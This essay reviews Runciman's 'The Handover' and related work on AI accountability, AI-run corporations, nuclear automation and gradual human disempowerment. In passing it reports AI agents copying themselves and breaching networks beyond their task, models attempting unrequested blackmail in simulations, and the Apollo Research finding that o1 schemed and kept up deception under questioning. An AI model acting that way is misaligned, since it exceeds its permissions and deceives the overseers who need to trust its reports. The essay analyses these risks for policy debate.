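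Donoghue says the central flaw in Runciman's comparison is that states and corporations consist of people and cannot exist apart from them, whereas AI increasingly can. Runciman partly concedes this, writing that states and corporations have so far not managed to "escape entirely from their human origins", and that thinking machines may change that. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, they deny that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, there will still be officials to appeal to, though this is less reassuring for AI systems that work outside any bureaucracy.

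### Could the law punish an AI?

Companies have long been hard to punish. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, complained that they do as they like because they have no bodies to kick and no souls to damn. The usual legal answer is to take their money. In *How to Count AIs*, the law and philosophy scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose doing the same with AI agents.

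They start with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in the swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which agent made that decision.

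Tracing the swarm to its human owner would help, but Arbel and colleagues think it would often not be enough. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, not just Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could most easily have prevented it. Likewise, an AI agent's owner may take reasonable care and still have no idea what the agent is about to do. In simulations, leading models have sometimes attempted blackmail that nobody asked for. Because agents pursue goals, a penalty that set back those goals could deter them, whether or not they are conscious or care about the law.

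But the penalty has to reach the right target. Imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as the other succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI system could behave like either pair of twins. Off switches have a similar problem, because ending one conversation does not shut down an agent if a thousand copies share its goal.

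Arbel and colleagues propose a solution called an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and face lawsuits, but its actions would have legal force only with its digital certificate. The AI managers would have good reason to share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals, because others might steal or waste the assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and over time the survivors would each behave like a single agent with something to lose. Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AI systems through their need for resources, which Bostrom saw as a danger.

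The vase example shows one limit of the plan. An A-corp with assets worth 1 point can't lose more than that. An even chance of losing everything is an expected loss of half a point, which is less than the extra box is worth, so it would break the vase. Requiring A-corps to hold large reserves or insurance would solve this for vases, but no reserve would cover a catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to collect it. The plan also gives AI systems legal control of the money and computing power that Bostrom feared they would seek. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running companies, because he expects criminals to be the main users. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control access to American markets and to computing power. This would work on agents that need to trade openly, but much less well on agents that could steal what they needed.

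### Accountability in 2026

For now, governments hold AI to account through the companies that develop it. Smith drew this lesson from *The Handover*, where he found that states and corporations are both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He could complain to a company with named executives and a business to protect, without having to establish what the agent had been trying to do. But the government could not demand an explanation or a remedy until it learned of the breach, about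 three months after it happened.

Three American states have passed laws to make developers disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will give developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Even the smallest of these developers takes in more than that in a day, so the duty to disclose may matter more than the fine.

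These laws might not have revealed the Medicare breach any sooner, because they require reports to American states, not to Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident also centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects may fall outside it. Arbel and colleagues point out that developers must assess whether a model could escape their control, but the law does not explain how to attribute an escape when millions of copies are running. Fining the developer would also not bring an escaped system back under control.

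Illinois has gone further than the other two states. Starting in 2028, its law will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors might find weak safeguards before an AI agent gets into someone else's system, as a bank examiner can find bad loans before a bank fails.

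## What could go wrong when states and corporations use AI, and what does Runciman propose?

Audits and fines work on companies because the people who run them have something to lose. States also depend on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Runciman worries most that AI could end this dependence. States and corporations would keep their power but no longer need the people who can object, hesitate or refuse.

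In *The end of work*, a Guardian article published with the book, Runciman (2023) explains why organisations still employ people for tasks that machines do better. Cameras call tennis lines more accurately than human eyes, and by 2021 the Australian and US Opens had replaced all their line judges. Wimbledon had kept its own. Yet more people than ever worked in sports officiating, partly because someone had to interpret the replays and partly because organisers want sports to look like human activities. Runciman concluded that most jobs would still need people, because the public would see a company that seemed to be run by machines as dangerous. He was less sure about jobs in the back rooms and "maybe even the boardrooms", which the public never sees.

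Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic tracking system in 2025. That July, an operator switched off part of the system by mistake, and it missed several calls in a match on Centre Court. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch it off. Runciman had told Lewis that when states and corporations talk about the efficiency of AI, they mean that it removes human error. Wimbledon's change also removed a human control, which hardly matters in tennis but would matter at a missile base.

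In the same article, *The end of work*, Runciman asks whether people might be phased out as horses were. The United States had about 25 million horses in 1908 and 3 million in 1960. He thinks people are safer because, unlike horses, they have a say in the organisations that could phase them out, and he adds, "We had better use it." But people may have that say largely because organisations need them, so they could lose it just when they most want to use it.

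### Competition and cooperation

In the introduction to *The Handover*, Runciman describes two possible futures. States and corporations might compete for control of AI, and he expects these battles to intensify, with China, the United States, the European Union and India each combining state and corporate power differently. Or states, corporations and AI systems might cooperate without considering human beings. He thinks this is possible because all three are inhuman and may have more in common with each other than with us.

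That is a weak reason to expect cooperation. Two oil companies have almost everything in common and still try to take each other's customers. Cooperation is more likely when each side has something the other wants. Smith gives a better example in his review, noting that AI has helped the American and Chinese states watch their citizens and that companies such as Meta and Google supply states with data. Some people, including officials and shareholders, still benefit from these arrangements, so for now "leaving people out" means leaving out most people rather than everyone.

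The United States had a conflict of the competitive kind in June 2026. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that allowed developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that participation was voluntary and that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government had directed the company to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national, and had not published the directive.

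Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Governments had used export controls to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes extending them to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, treats the result as licensing in practice.

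This supports Runciman's view that states are still stronger than corporations, and shows that a state can quickly switch off a commercial AI model, at least while one company in its territory controls it. But people made the decisions on both sides, and their motives are in dispute. Anthropic had refused to let its products be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that the Pentagon ended an agreement with the company as a result and later declared it a supply chain risk. Some observers thought the export order was issued out of pique. If they are right, this was an ordinary political quarrel, and describing it as a competition between machines is more misleading than helpful.

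### A game of chicken

Runciman's clearest example of why a state would remove people from its decisions is nuclear deterrence. He compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He told Lewis that a state can get round the problem by having a robot press the button, "because the robot won't have qualms". In a crisis over Taiwan, China and the United States would each want to show that it had fewer people involved in its decisions than the other did.

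Suppose states A and B are in a crisis, and each can hold firm or back down. The table below illustrates the reasoning with invented numbers. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B backs down | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs down** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds firm** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will hold firm, then holding firm is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p* to A, and backing down is worth −*p*. Holding firm is better only if *p* is below 1 in 100. A therefore has a reason to convince B that A will not back down. If A hands the decision to a machine that always holds firm, and B knows this, B gets −1 by backing down and −100 by holding firm. B backs down, and A gains a point without firing anything. B could do the same to A. If both hand over control before either learns what the other has done, each gets −100.

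The strategist Herman Kahn described a human version of this in the 1960s, in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. But with the payoffs in the table, a state gains from committing itself only if it goes first, because once B knows that A has automated its decision, B does better by keeping people who can back down. Runciman's arms race therefore requires another condition, such as secrecy about what each side has built, or a fear on both sides of being second. States can also automate partially. With these payoffs, A only has to raise the chance that it will hold firm to just over 1 in 100 to make B back down. A might therefore think a small reduction in human control is worth the risk, and B might then make one of its own.

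A machine is also less convincing than a missing steering wheel, because a government can secretly keep a way to override it. Nor would a machine necessarily act without hesitation, since its designers could program it to wait for confirmation.

The historical evidence for this race is mixed. In the 1980s, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after a nuclear attack. The system they built, Perimeter, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. The Soviets also kept it secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten an opponent into swerving. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is hard to verify, but it is the opposite of the signal Runciman expected the two countries to send.

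Most autonomous weapons have little to do with the game of chicken. An army wants a drone that can find its own target because an enemy can jam the radio link to a pilot, or because one soldier can't fly fifty drones. These reasons are stronger than Runciman's in one way, because they still apply after the other side has automated.

Governments have made slow progress on rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, United Nations talks ended with a pledge to develop, within two years, rules for weapons that work with little or no human oversight. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots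 agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as no firm commitment. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reported in December that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the UN's two years are up.

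Runciman's general claim that the danger lies with states cannot explain why states disagreed about binding rules. The states that opposed the rules are major arms producers, which fits his claim, but the countries that wanted them are states as well.

### When institutions stop needing people

Runciman says that AI may let states and corporations escape their human origins, but he says less about how this could happen. Kulveit and colleagues supply much of that detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They do not cite *The Handover*, though they discuss a paper by Leggett (2021) that describes corporations as machines with a single purpose.

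They argue that a government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive, so it has a reason to educate them and give them some say. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, have less need to do either. These states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay no tax have less reason to get involved in politics. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

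A government's need for police and soldiers also limits its power. Even in a dictatorship, they may refuse an order or let the government fall if it harms the people they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this check and might allow a government to stop a protest before it began. An oil state still needs human guards, so a state with a large automated army could depend less on its people than any rentier state has.

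Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might remain comfortable, keep voting and enjoy good public services but have less and less influence over what happens. Or they might lose the means to live, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Their argument also connects Runciman's two scenarios: if states and corporations compete hard enough, and people slow them down, they will exclude people even without agreeing to do so.

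Norway is a partial counterexample. It has had huge oil revenues since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. Strong institutions can therefore outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, and Norwegians still staff its ministries and army.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with little resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it, such as organised opposition. He expects major conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they think is coming. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly,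 workers who expect AI to make them powerless might strike or vote against it while they still have power.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect corporate influence over policy and public opinion to weaken it. Jedlička is right that this doesn't make failure inevitable. But the expectations he discusses can also make things worse, because a government that expects its rival to automate may automate first.

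Arbel and colleagues' proposal for companies run by AI systems has the same problem, since such companies could speed up disempowerment. They reply that the protection will have to be political, because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. That answer is reasonable for the next few elections but less reassuring over a longer period, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that a vote loses much of its power once a government no longer needs the voters.

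### Answers and decisions

Runciman's first proposal is that machines supply answers while people keep making the decisions and taking responsibility for them. A doctor may rely on a machine to find a cancer, for instance, but she still has to explain the result and discuss what to do. Politics involves a harder trade-off. Eagleton quotes him as saying that giving more political power to AI would bring "better answers" but "worse accountability", whereas more public participation would do the reverse.

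The distinction is sound in principle. A machine may be able to estimate how many lives a new hospital would save, but people still have to decide whether to build it or cut taxes. However, a machine consulted only for answers can end up making the decisions, without anyone having chosen to hand them over. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems what laws to pass, then how to write them, and eventually what the existing law is. The politicians still vote, but on options they did not devise and may not understand.

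Pressure to be accurate can have the same effect. Suppose an official checks 200 recommendations a day from a system that is right 98 per cent of the time, and four are wrong. She overrules ten, catching two of the four mistakes but also rejecting eight correct recommendations. The day ends with ten errors, when accepting every recommendation would have left four. Her manager will probably tell her to overrule the system less often, and through a series of sensible steps like this she ends up approving whatever it recommends.

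Something close to this happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a self-learning system to choose childcare benefit claims for officials to check. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials got no explanation of why a claim had a high risk score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Much of the harm came from harsh rules, written by people, that made parents repay everything after a small mistake. The resignation shows that a government can still be held accountable when it uses automated systems, though it came years too late for many of the families.

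AI companies are delegating some of their own work too. In October 2024 Google said that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. As the amount grows, engineers have less time to read it and good reason to let AI do some of the reviewing. If they do, the company relies on one AI system to check another's code. Engineers may still be responsible for the product, but if they couldn't check the work themselves, they are only there to take the blame.

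Runciman's division also depends on the answers being honest. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes acted against their developers' wishes to pursue a goal they had been given. When researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 model about what it had done, it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of their follow-up questions. These were artificial tests of a model that is now old, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current systems lie. But the tests do show why keeping the final decision may not be enough, since a minister choosing between three options has little control if a machine has misdescribed all of them.

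Human advisers mislead ministers as well, and ministers protect themselves by asking advisers with different interests. Ministers could do the same with AI by asking systems from different companies. That would help if the systems made different mistakes, but it would help less if they had learned from similar data or had similar reasons to deceive.

### Using states and corporations to restrain AI

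Runciman's other remedies are to redesign the institutions that control AI, as he suggested to Lewis, and to use states and corporations to restrain the technology. Merion West's reviewer reads the book as a plea for liberal democratic states to discipline, and perhaps disempower, the people who now control AI. Relying on states and corporations makes sense because nobody else has the necessary power. A state can inspect a data centre, which a citizen can't do, and a company can refuse to sell a dangerous system.

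Runciman's account of good institutions makes the redesign harder. He admires the American state because it is an impersonal machine, and he thinks Donald Trump is dangerous because he makes it personal. An automated state would be more impersonal than any that has existed, so Runciman has to explain how much human involvement he wants. The best answer may be that officials should follow rules whoever is in power, but still be able to notice when the rules produce something monstrous. That is a reason to keep people in many positions throughout the state, as well as one accountable person at the top.

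Runciman's proposal also has an obvious difficulty, because it relies for protection on the agents he considers most dangerous. Smith accepts that states and corporations are the best available restraint on AI, but says both are using it in ways that undermine freedom and look unlikely to contain it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the related problem that governing AI by law becomes "dizzyingly circular" if AI systems help to write and apply the rules.

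Even a restraint that works can move the danger elsewhere. If AI puts most people out of work, the state could tax AI companies to give everyone an income. This would protect people from the companies, but as Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens who once supported the state would then depend on it, and the state could threaten to stop paying them.

Runciman could reply that states and corporations do not have to be trustworthy if they restrain each other. Anthropic refused to help with surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government showed that it could stop Anthropic from selling a model. Each limited the other, whatever their motives. But this protection depends on his competitive scenario. If the government and Anthropic had agreed about surveillance, neither would have had a reason to stop it.

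Kulveit and colleagues offer more specific proposals, including human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They also suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A country that kept people in its offices and factories might become poorer and weaker than one that replaced them with AI, so its government would face pressure to drop the limits unless other countries adopted them too.
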